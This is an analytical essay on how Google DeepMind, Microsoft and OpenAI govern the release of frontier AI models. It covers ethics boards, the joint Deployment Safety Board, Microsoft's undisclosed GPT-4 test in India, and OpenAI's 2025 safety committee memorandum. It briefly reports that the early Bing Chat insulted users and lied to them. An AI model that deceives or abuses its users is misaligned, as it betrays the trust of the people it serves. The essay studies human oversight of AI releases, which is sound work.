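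Suleyman also wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with "Google accounts, products or services". In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and DeepMind announced days later that Streams and its team would move there. The partner hospitals got three days' notice, according to documents that Hodson cites. DeepMind replied that no contract had moved to Google yet, that none would without the hospital's consent, and that the change did not allow Google to use the data in other products.

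One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight, and that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended the arrangement on the grounds that members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

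Meanwhile the founders were asking Google for more independence for the whole company. These talks lasted for years and ended in April 2021, when DeepMind told its staff they were over. Parmy Olson broke the story in The Wall Street Journal the following month. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a summary of her article, the founders had suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. Google answered that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind, which had lost £477 million in 2019 alone.

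The founders' request is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Hodson's account. If they already had secure legal control of any future AGI, they had less reason to spend years seeking a new structure for the same purpose. They seem to have thought the 2014 terms were not enough, perhaps because they doubted the agreement would hold up against a determined owner, or because they wanted to protect the technology that would come before AGI. They also had less bargaining power than before the sale. In 2013 they could have sold to someone else, but by 2021 Google owned all the shares and was covering DeepMind's losses.

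Olson reported that the Advanced Technology Review Council, a different ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's work from then on. The council was reportedly Google's highest review board. She did not say what had happened to the original Ethics Board. If the council took over the original board's role, a group made up mostly of Google executives had replaced the neutral body that Tallinn described.

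DeepMind's spokesperson did not dispute that the talks had failed. The spokesperson said the company had "discussed and explored different structures" within Alphabet, Google's parent company, and still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. Operational autonomy could mean freedom to choose research projects and hire staff, but not necessarily the power to refuse a release that Google wants.

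### Who approves Google's models now

In 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI lab, and made Hassabis chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind. The unit develops the Gemini models, so the people who decide on its releases are deciding on Google's main AI products.

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews every model launch and "approves model releases", while other reviewers handle the products built on those models. Google's description of the forum does not name its members or explain who can overrule it.

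Several other bodies give advice. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, makes recommendations about the long-term risks and benefits of AGI. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists two more. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the unit's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King, checks projects against Google's published AI principles and advises the teams. Legg leads the other, the AGI Safety Council.

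Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google tests each new frontier model before its first outside release to see whether it has reached certain thresholds in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. If it has, Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not identify this function in the framework's short section on governance. It is probably the Launch Review forum, but a model that has crossed a threshold might go to someone more senior.

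*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a paper by a member of the research group GovAI, criticises Google's framework for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. OpenAI's framework is clearer, since it gives the decision to the chief executive. The paper calls the new version of Google's framework an improvement overall, partly because its lower thresholds lead Google to act earlier.

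Whoever makes the decision at Google has a lot of discretion. When judging the risk of misuse, the reviewers may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If one does, Google's release would add less danger and can be easier to approve. Google reviews the framework at least once a year, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", also unnamed, review any new version.

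Outsiders mostly see the results of these reviews through model cards, which are short public summaries of how a developer built and tested a model. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but they had still not appeared a week later. Fortune later reported that Google had eventually published a card and said it would issue a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, a critic, worried that specialised versions of a model might then be released without separate results, even though they can behave differently from the original.

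Google did better with Gemini 3. At launch, it published a report explaining how it had tested the model against its thresholds and why it considered the model safe to release. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. But even a prompt and thorough report like this does not show whether anyone at the Launch Review forum wanted to delay the release.

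### Did the condition work?

Before the sale, DeepMind was independent, and its directors could have stopped a release. Afterwards the Ethics Board may have had authority over AGI, but Google made the final decisions on everything else. Today the Launch Review forum approves releases, and Google's senior management can presumably overrule it. Only DeepMind, which Google owned, and perhaps its founders, who worked there, might have been able to enforce the 2014 promise. The promise has not been publicly tested, since no known account describes the Ethics Board approving, delaying or refusing anything.

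The health panel suggests that the condition failed more because nobody outside Google could enforce it than because nobody outside could observe it. Outsiders knew who sat on that panel, and its members could speak freely, but they had no power to stop the move to Google. By DeepMind's own account, the hospitals did have some power, because Google needed their consent to take over the contracts. As far as anyone has reported, no outside party had similar rights over the Ethics Board.

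However, it may be too strong to say that the AGI agreement failed, because if it is still in force, the event that would trigger it may not have happened yet.

A more favourable view is that the founders protected DeepMind through their personal influence. Hodson found in 2019 that Google had not interfered much outside the health business. Many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google did not want to lose them to a competitor. Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, also sympathised with DeepMind's aims. The 2023 merger put Hassabis in charge of Google's own researchers too. He heads the unit whose forum approves Gemini releases, which probably gives him more say over Google's models than a seat on the Ethics Board would have.

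This influence did not win the founders the independence they asked for. A source close to DeepMind also told Hodson that Alphabet had postponed the founders' earn-outs by two years, which would have made it more expensive for them to threaten to leave. Hassabis also now has to compete, which is the larger difficulty. When Mallaby asked him how he felt about the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, he answered, "this is war". He may still insist on careful testing, but he has strong reasons to launch quickly, and there is no public example of him holding back a Gemini model on safety grounds. His influence probably explains DeepMind's freedom in research better than the contract does, but neither is known to have delayed a release.

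Hassabis has since proposed that a standards body outside the company review models for up to 30 days before release. Developers would at first take part voluntarily. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* welcomes the idea but argues that a government regulator needs to supervise the body, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the securities industry's self-regulator. Without that regulator, Google could still release a model over the reviewers' objections.

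## Microsoft and OpenAI: a joint safety board and a licence to ship the same models

Google owned DeepMind outright, but Microsoft invested in OpenAI without buying it. Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* (2026). It also obtained a licence to build its own products on OpenAI's models, and the licence has probably mattered more for safety reviews than the shares have.

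In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had warned Microsoft that an early launch could produce inaccurate and strange answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Techyes. Within days of the launch, users found that the chatbot could insult them and lie to them. OpenAI held back its own GPT-4 product until March, but the public could already use a version of the model through Bing.

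Much of the evidence about the partnership comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the competitor xAI, accused OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. He also accused Microsoft of aiding them (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). Before the trial, the technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 exhibits that Musk's side had selected to support his claims.

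### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that was supposed to review their most capable models before release. Microsoft (2023) described it in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit and dated the board's processes to 2021, before any law required such a review.

The two companies jointly defined capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a product. Staff then prepared documents for the DSB on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Staff drew on Microsoft's internal responsible AI standard and OpenAI's experience, and included adversarial testing and outside evaluations where they thought these appropriate. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft said that several frontier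 models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

Microsoft then ran its own second review, of the model inside a product. A product team can add protections that the bare model lacks, such as filters or a limit on conversation length, and measure whether they work. A model bound for Bing therefore had to pass both reviews, and OpenAI took part only in the first.

Microsoft did not explain what the DSB could do about a model it considered unsafe. We don't know how many members it had, who appointed them or how they voted. If each company appointed three of six members and they split evenly over a release, the tie would block the model if approval required a majority, but let it through if blocking required one. We also don't know whether either company's chief executive could overrule the DSB, or who decided whether a model had reached a threshold. A company that could make that decision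 itself could avoid the review by classifying a model as below the threshold.

### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the DSB had approved it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that Microsoft went ahead without clearance and against OpenAI's advice, and that the users did not know which model they were talking to. Their investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, and took a year and a half, according to Fortune (2026). Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their account.

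Microsoft could do this because it already had the model. It later said that OpenAI had shared its next-generation model in the summer of 2022, months before either company released it. Once a licensee has a working copy, a safety review can restrain the licensee only if the licensee follows the review rules or someone enforces them.

On 23 November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's support site that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023). The complaint seems to have come from the test. The user found the chatbot rude, as many people would find Bing Chat three months later, but the complaint does not establish which model was running. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models".

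Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. In August 2024, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft had changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Madhyamam must therefore be wrong to place the reversal after the later New Yorker article.

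It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI had advised against it and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff objected to a proposal and never learned that Microsoft had gone ahead. But the article also reports that Altman failed to mention the test at a board meeting, which is a fair criticism only if he knew about it. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about the test informally after that meeting. Windows Central described an earlier report with the same allegation about Altman and noted that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

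Nobody has reported serious harm from the test, and a rude search engine is much less serious than the severe harm that OpenAI's framework covers. The episode matters because one of the companies released the model without completing a procedure they had both agreed on. Jacob Hilton, a researcher quoted in the New Yorker article, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft may have broken a binding rule, understood the DSB's approval as advice, or thought that a limited test in one country did not count as a release. The trigger that Microsoft described in October 2023 seems broad enough to cover such a test, but the companies could have tightened the wording after 2022.

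Whichever explanation is right, there is no report that Microsoft faced a penalty. According to GeekWire, the companies had begun negotiating Microsoft's $10 billion investment in the summer of 2022 and completed it in January 2023. OpenAI was therefore seeking money from the company whose compliance it would have had to challenge. That may best explain why the matter went no further, although no known document proves it.

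### The separate dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Some reports merge the Indian test with a disagreement inside OpenAI about a year later. The disagreement was over whether Altman had told the truth about the need for a DSB review of GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model that OpenAI released in November 2023. Microsoft was not accused of releasing GPT-4 Turbo early.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the most direct evidence, in a recorded deposition that the jury watched in May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had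 joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to Techyes. The Wall Street Journal had reported the same exchange in 2025, naming the model as GPT-4 Turbo and writing that Kwon did not know where Altman had got that impression.

Murati was a senior executive who was directly involved, and she testified under oath, so her testimony deserves considerable weight. She also said that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", which suggests that she objected to how he ran the company and did not regard this particular model as a serious danger. Her answer shows that she thought his statement was false, but it does not establish that OpenAI released the model without a review.

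Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, did make that stronger allegation. He raised it while questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial daily. Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because he was answering a hypothetical, his reply isn't evidence that Altman did these things.

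Still, Schizer's point also applies to the Indian test. If a company skips the review of a harmless model, the good outcome doesn't show whether its procedure would stop a dangerous one. Skipping a review without consequences may even make people more willing to skip the next.

OpenAI's directors were poorly placed to notice such lapses. Two of them, McCauley and Helen Toner, said in depositions they had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Altman described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months. He acknowledged, however, that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release.

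The Wall Street Journal also reported in 2025 that, around the time of that incident, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three new features for GPT-4. Toner asked for evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one. If that is accurate, the safety board's decisions did not reliably reach OpenAI's directors even when it was working. McCauley told the court that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.

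### What the trial settled

The safety episodes were a small part of the trial. OpenAI and Microsoft argued that Musk had supported a for-profit arm, and that he was suing because he had failed to take control of OpenAI and wanted to damage a competitor. Microsoft's lawyer mostly talked about money when he cross-examined Schizer. He pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission that it could not afford to pursue.

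The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also kept the larger argument about AI risk from the jury. When Molo said in court that AI could kill everyone, she barred such statements in front of the jurors and noted that Musk had founded his own AI company. The question before the jurors was whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, and they could have answered it without deciding whether anyone had bypassed the DSB.

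The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) because he had missed the time limit for suing. The verdict therefore did not settle the allegations about safety reviews. The testimony is still useful, but no court has decided which witnesses were right.

### What each contract let Microsoft ship

In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them and its exclusive cloud provider. The 36-page contract from that year became public as a trial exhibit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

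Under the early terms, Microsoft could ship products based on OpenAI's models below the level of AGI. OpenAI's board could declare that the company had built AGI, which would have cut Microsoft off from future models above that level. The board did not need Microsoft's agreement to do this, which gave a small nonprofit strong power over its largest investor.

But the clause was badly suited to an ordinary safety review. GPT-4 could not do most economically valuable work, so the directors could not have used the clause to stop the test in India. Nor could they have used it to stop a model that was dangerously good at hacking but mediocre at everything else. To hold back either model, OpenAI would have needed a term that made delivery or release depend on a completed review. No such term in the 2019 contract has been reported, and the way Microsoft received GPT-4 suggests that delivery did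 not wait for the DSB.

The companies changed the test for AGI in 2023. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's revenue in 2023 was $2 billion, so under the new test it could not end Microsoft's access to its models until well into the future. Until then Microsoft could go on shipping those models, however capable they became. Profit is also a poor measure of danger, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might earn very little.

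An October 2025 agreement removed most of OpenAI's remaining power to withhold technology from Microsoft. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent panel of experts must now verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first.

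The panel protects Microsoft from an AGI declaration that OpenAI makes only to escape the contract. It has no known role in deciding whether a model is safe to release. Even if the panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, Microsoft could keep using the models for years.

The phrase about guardrails is the only part of the announced terms that connects the licence to safety, and the companies have not published a definition of it. It might require Microsoft to use whatever protections OpenAI specifies, which would give OpenAI some control over Microsoft's products. It might equally let Microsoft choose its own protections, provided it can defend them as appropriate. In the announcement, the phrase refers to models developed after AGI, so it may not cover the models Microsoft sells today.

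OpenAI listed models meant only for internal use as part of its research. If a model fails its safety review, OpenAI might keep it for its own staff, but the company did not explain whether Microsoft could then put that model into a product.

Simon Willison, a programmer who collected the successive versions of the AGI clause, quotes a joint statement of 27 February 2026 in which the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. They amended the contract again on 27 April, the day before the trial began. Microsoft kept its licence but lost its exclusivity, which left OpenAI free to sell its models through competing cloud companies. An AGI declaration would previously have ended that exclusivity, so the clause now has less effect. With more distributors, more companies may have to act when OpenAI wants to withdraw a model.

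### Approval rights, revenue targets and the choice of directors

Microsoft had influence over OpenAI beyond the licence. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 describes a right to approve "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block them alone. The decisions that GeekWire lists from the memo do not include releasing a model.

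Michael Wetter, who worked on acquisitions and investments at Microsoft, stressed in his deposition that the company had no seat on OpenAI's board and "zero voting rights". But he confirmed that Microsoft's approval rights covered OpenAI's planned conversion into a public benefit corporation in 2025. Without Microsoft's consent, OpenAI stood to lose a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank, which depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of that year.

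This helps to explain the new contract of October 2025. Microsoft was in a strong position to ask for something in return for its approval, and OpenAI gave up its ability to cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI. Microsoft also gave things up, including its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, so OpenAI's concession was not simply in exchange for Microsoft's consent. Still, the negotiation shows how an investor can use a consent right over a company's structure to get better terms on its models.

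OpenAI was also under pressure to raise revenue. Murati wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people at OpenAI cited most often that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, considered this necessary to justify the next investment, of up to $10 billion. Murati testified that Altman had told her the same. If Microsoft did hold this view, the target worked rather like an earn-out, since OpenAI would receive the money only after it had sold enough. But the evidence of Microsoft's view is second-hand, and Altman may have exaggerated the company's demand to motivate his staff.

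In a text exchange in January 2023, Altman asked Nadella when he would like OpenAI to start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that "sooner is best". ChatGPT was already public, so the question was about a subscription and had no obvious bearing on a safety review. But the exchange shows that OpenAI's chief executive consulted the company's largest investor on the timing of a product.

Microsoft's influence was greatest in November 2023. The directors fired Altman on Friday the 17th without consulting Microsoft, and Murati warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. Nadella testified at the trial that he was "pretty surprised". He wanted the directors to explain what Altman had done, and he worried that many OpenAI employees would leave.

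By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. On Sunday Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire them. He later confirmed that this would have cost roughly $25 billion, and said in his deposition that he made the offer because the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. The offer weakened the directors' position. They could legally remove the chief executive, but much of the staff could then move to a company that already had a licence to OpenAI's models.

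On Tuesday, Altman and the Microsoft executives texted about who should sit on a new board. When Altman asked whether one person would be acceptable, Nadella answered "No" and Scott added "strong strong no". They also suggested candidates, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave his opinion of several. The names of the people who did not get a seat are blacked out in the public copy of the messages. That night OpenAI announced Altman's return and a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo.

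One of Musk's lawyers told reporters that Nadella had confirmed in court that he personally vetted and approved the nonprofit's new directors, according to California Insider. This is an opponent's summary of the testimony, and the messages support a slightly weaker claim. Smith objected to Summers as "too risky", but Summers still joined the board. Altman had said that he would accept Summers and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Microsoft thus had no formal veto, but Altman did seek its agreement, and nobody is known to have joined after Nadella flatly refused them.

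This matters for model releases because OpenAI's directors can overrule its chief executive, and the new directors took office after discussions with Microsoft, which profited from those releases. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that she was concerned because the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. No source shows that Microsoft chose them to speed up releases. Nadella said he was concerned about stability, and an investor could reasonably want experienced directors after a chaotic weekend.

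### Who could stop a release

Before Microsoft invested, only OpenAI could release OpenAI's models, and its nonprofit board could block a release. After the deal, the board could still block OpenAI's own products, although it was not told about ChatGPT in time to do so. Microsoft decided whether to release the products it built with the same models. The joint safety board (DSB) was supposed to review each model before either company used it, but nothing published shows that it could block a release that one of them was determined to make.

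As far as is known, only the two companies could enforce this arrangement. To do so, OpenAI would have had to act against Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power and largest investor. Microsoft would have been better placed to enforce the rules against OpenAI, but it had a commercial interest in getting new models quickly. The Indian users had no part in the agreement and didn't know they were testing anything.

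The arrangement failed in the Indian test, the clearest known case in which it came under pressure. Microsoft released the model and explained itself only afterwards. The GPT-4 Turbo case was about whether OpenAI's own chief executive would respect the review, and the evidence on that is still disputed.

It is unclear whether the DSB still operates. Microsoft's October 2023 statement is the latest known first-hand description of the board's work, and the 2026 testimony about the board concerned events in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not assign the DSB a role. The companies may have closed the board or may still use it under the confidential parts of their contract. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, can halt OpenAI's releases, but there is no public evidence that it can halt Microsoft's.

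In October 2026 a committee of British MPs asked AI companies what they would do if the security services warned them that a model was dangerous. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company could pause the model's deployment or training, or decide not to release it, if it controlled the model. He added that OpenAI does not always control its models when someone else makes them available, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. He did not name Microsoft, but Microsoft has been licensed to offer OpenAI's models for longer than any other company.

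## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring: a committee that can halt releases

In October 2025, while renegotiating Microsoft's licence, OpenAI changed its legal structure. Two state attorneys general set conditions on the change, and California's attorney general published a signed agreement that covers who can halt the release of OpenAI's models. This agreement is probably the best public example of a safety condition attached to a company deal, because anyone can read the wording.

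### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money and capped investors' profits. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole enterprise, so before the restructuring it could stop a release for any reason. In practice its control was weaker. When the board fired Altman in 2023, he was back as CEO within days.

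In December 2024 OpenAI proposed converting its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold a minority of the shares and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, OpenAI told California's attorney general that many investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role.

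The two states had a say because OpenAI was a charity, which has no shareholders to object if its directors give away its property. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, even if incorporated elsewhere. Either official could have asked a court to block the plan.

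Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began reviewing the restructuring in October 2024. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation lasted about a year and a half, according to his office. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the public benefit corporation (PBC), and it completed the restructuring on 28 October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time.

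Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta signed a similar agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a coalition of critics judged the result a substantial improvement on the December proposal but a significant downgrade from the old structure, because the nonprofit kept direct control only over safety and security decisions and the choice of the PBC's directors.

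### What the memorandum gives the committee

The nonprofit's board already had a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Paragraph 9 of the memorandum keeps it within the nonprofit and requires the PBC to sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require protective measures, including halting a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds that would normally permit release under OpenAI's safety framework. The framework does not mention this power. It makes the SSC much stronger than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations.

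Under paragraph 8, the PBC's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and the same rule covers the SSC's decisions. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". A director therefore can't justify an early launch by pointing to the revenue a delay would lose. But a director could still vote for an early release with only the mission in mind if they believed that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. OpenAI has suggested this, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

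Paragraph 10 requires the SSC's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and bars the chair from sitting on the PBC's. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has held the post since before the restructuring. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives whatever information its directors receive. This access helps him only if managers keep the directors informed, which they did not do before ChatGPT's launch. The SSC's other members may sit on both boards. Since the memorandum contains no voting rule for the SSC, they could presumably outvote him.

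A resolution of the nonprofit's board from 15 September 2024 and the contract with the PBC define the SSC's authority in detail, but OpenAI has published neither. The memorandum requires the approval right to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but outsiders don't know what that practice was. The PBC might need the SSC's approval before every release, or it might be free to release a model unless the SSC objects in time. The second arrangement would be much weaker, because a busy or badly informed committee could fail to object in time. Bonta's office should know which arrangement applies, since OpenAI had to send him the contract and must send him any material amendment.

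The nonprofit's board can also change the SSC's authority. Paragraph 11 requires the board to notify the attorney general before any material change, but the board doesn't need his consent, and the paragraph sets no minimum notice period.

The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour growth, because it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The warrant resembles an earn-out, but its deadline is so distant that a delay of a few weeks would rarely affect the payment. The SSC is therefore probably under much less pressure than founders who lose $400 million if a model is late.

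### A hypothetical purchase of OpenAI

Suppose that in 2027 a large technology company offers $1 trillion in cash for the whole PBC. The buyer wants its own managers to approve future releases, without an outside committee that can veto them.

The PBC's directors would negotiate first. They may consider shareholders' interests when discussing the price but not when deciding a safety issue, and it is unclear which rule covers a decision to sell. A plan to abolish the SSC looks like a safety issue, but the directors might argue that the sale is a commercial decision and that the new owner would decide the SSC's future separately.

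Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the nonprofit's prior written approval to enter into a definitive agreement for a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets. The memorandum does not define the first term, but in start-up charters it usually covers a merger or the sale of most of the business. The nonprofit could block the deal, or approve it on condition that the buyer keep the SSC. It would have the most bargaining power at this point because nobody would yet be bound.

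Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control. The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete one does not count. For example, if the nonprofit filed on 2 March but left out the buyer's plans for the SSC, the attorney general could argue that the notice was incomplete. If it supplied the plans on 16 March, it could not consent before 6 April. Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts to examine the deal at the nonprofit's expense.

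The memorandum does not expressly let the attorney general refuse. Paragraph 20 mentions the cost of "making the determination", but no paragraph specifies what the attorney general would determine or what would happen if the answer were no. To stop the sale, the attorney general would have to persuade the nonprofit's directors or ask a court to intervene. The memorandum preserves the office's general powers over charities, so it could sue, but three weeks is a short time to understand a trillion-dollar merger and prepare a lawsuit. Delaware's attorney general would also receive advance notice and could bring a separate case.

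The decision would thus rest mainly with the nonprofit's directors, who owe their duties to the mission. The nonprofit's share of the PBC has probably fallen since 2025 because OpenAI has raised more money. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the share at about 22% if all the money raised that March had bought new shares. The nonprofit would then receive about $220 billion from the sale, and the directors could make a serious argument that it would do more good with the money than with a veto over one company. Obsolete, which opposed the restructuring, suggested that a fully independent nonprofit with $150 billion might serve the mission better by campaigning for binding safeguards on the whole industry. But the sale would be hard to reverse, and the nonprofit might no longer be able to halt a dangerous model from its former company.

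The protection largely ends if the nonprofit gives up its Class N shares, because it can appoint the PBC's directors and use its approval rights under paragraph 7 only while it holds them. Paragraph 2 lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the shares, and a buyer paying for full control would insist that it do so. The duty to notify the attorney general would also lose most of its effect, since it applies when the nonprofit is about to consent to something, and the new owner would no longer need its consent. The owner could then probably remove the mission-only rule from the PBC's charter.

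The paragraphs on the SSC contain no such time limit, so California could argue that the committee must keep its authority after a sale. However, the SSC's authority over the PBC comes from the unpublished contract, which might bind the PBC under any owner or might end at a change of control. The memorandum is between the nonprofit and the attorney general, so the buyer would have made no promises to California unless it had signed a new agreement.

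A buyer could also bypass the PBC's board by buying shares directly from investors. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's charter allows a two-thirds vote of the shareholders to remove directors, but shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the nonprofit held 26%, the other shareholders held 74%, enough to win such a vote if nearly all of them agreed. The buyer could then remove directors it considered too cautious, but the nonprofit would choose their replacements. As long as the nonprofit kept its Class N shares, the buyer could pressure the board this way but not control it.

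### Who can enforce the terms

OpenAI's arrangement is much stronger than DeepMind's in one respect, because someone outside the company can enforce it. California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, so OpenAI can't withdraw on its own. But a later attorney general might choose not to enforce it or agree to end it.

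The attorneys general can also act against nonprofit directors who neglect their duties to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that this power would, in principle, cover an SSC that released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Jennings told the Financial Times soon after the restructuring that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

The nonprofit can presumably enforce the SSC's contract against the PBC, but most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would have to authorise a lawsuit against a company they help run. The public has no role in the memorandum's dispute procedure, so it would depend on the attorneys general to notice if the SSC failed to act.

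Noticing may be difficult. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and issued a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA. In November his office was still complaining that OpenAI had given it little beyond public information. An attorney general reviewing a purchase would be in a stronger position to get information, because under paragraph 20 the 21-day period would not start until the nonprofit had supplied the material facts.

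California sued both the nonprofit and the PBC on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply whether or not a business has signed a memorandum. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct he considers illegal, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. If California wins, the court could impose safety duties on OpenAI that go beyond the 2025 terms.

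### Two formal delays

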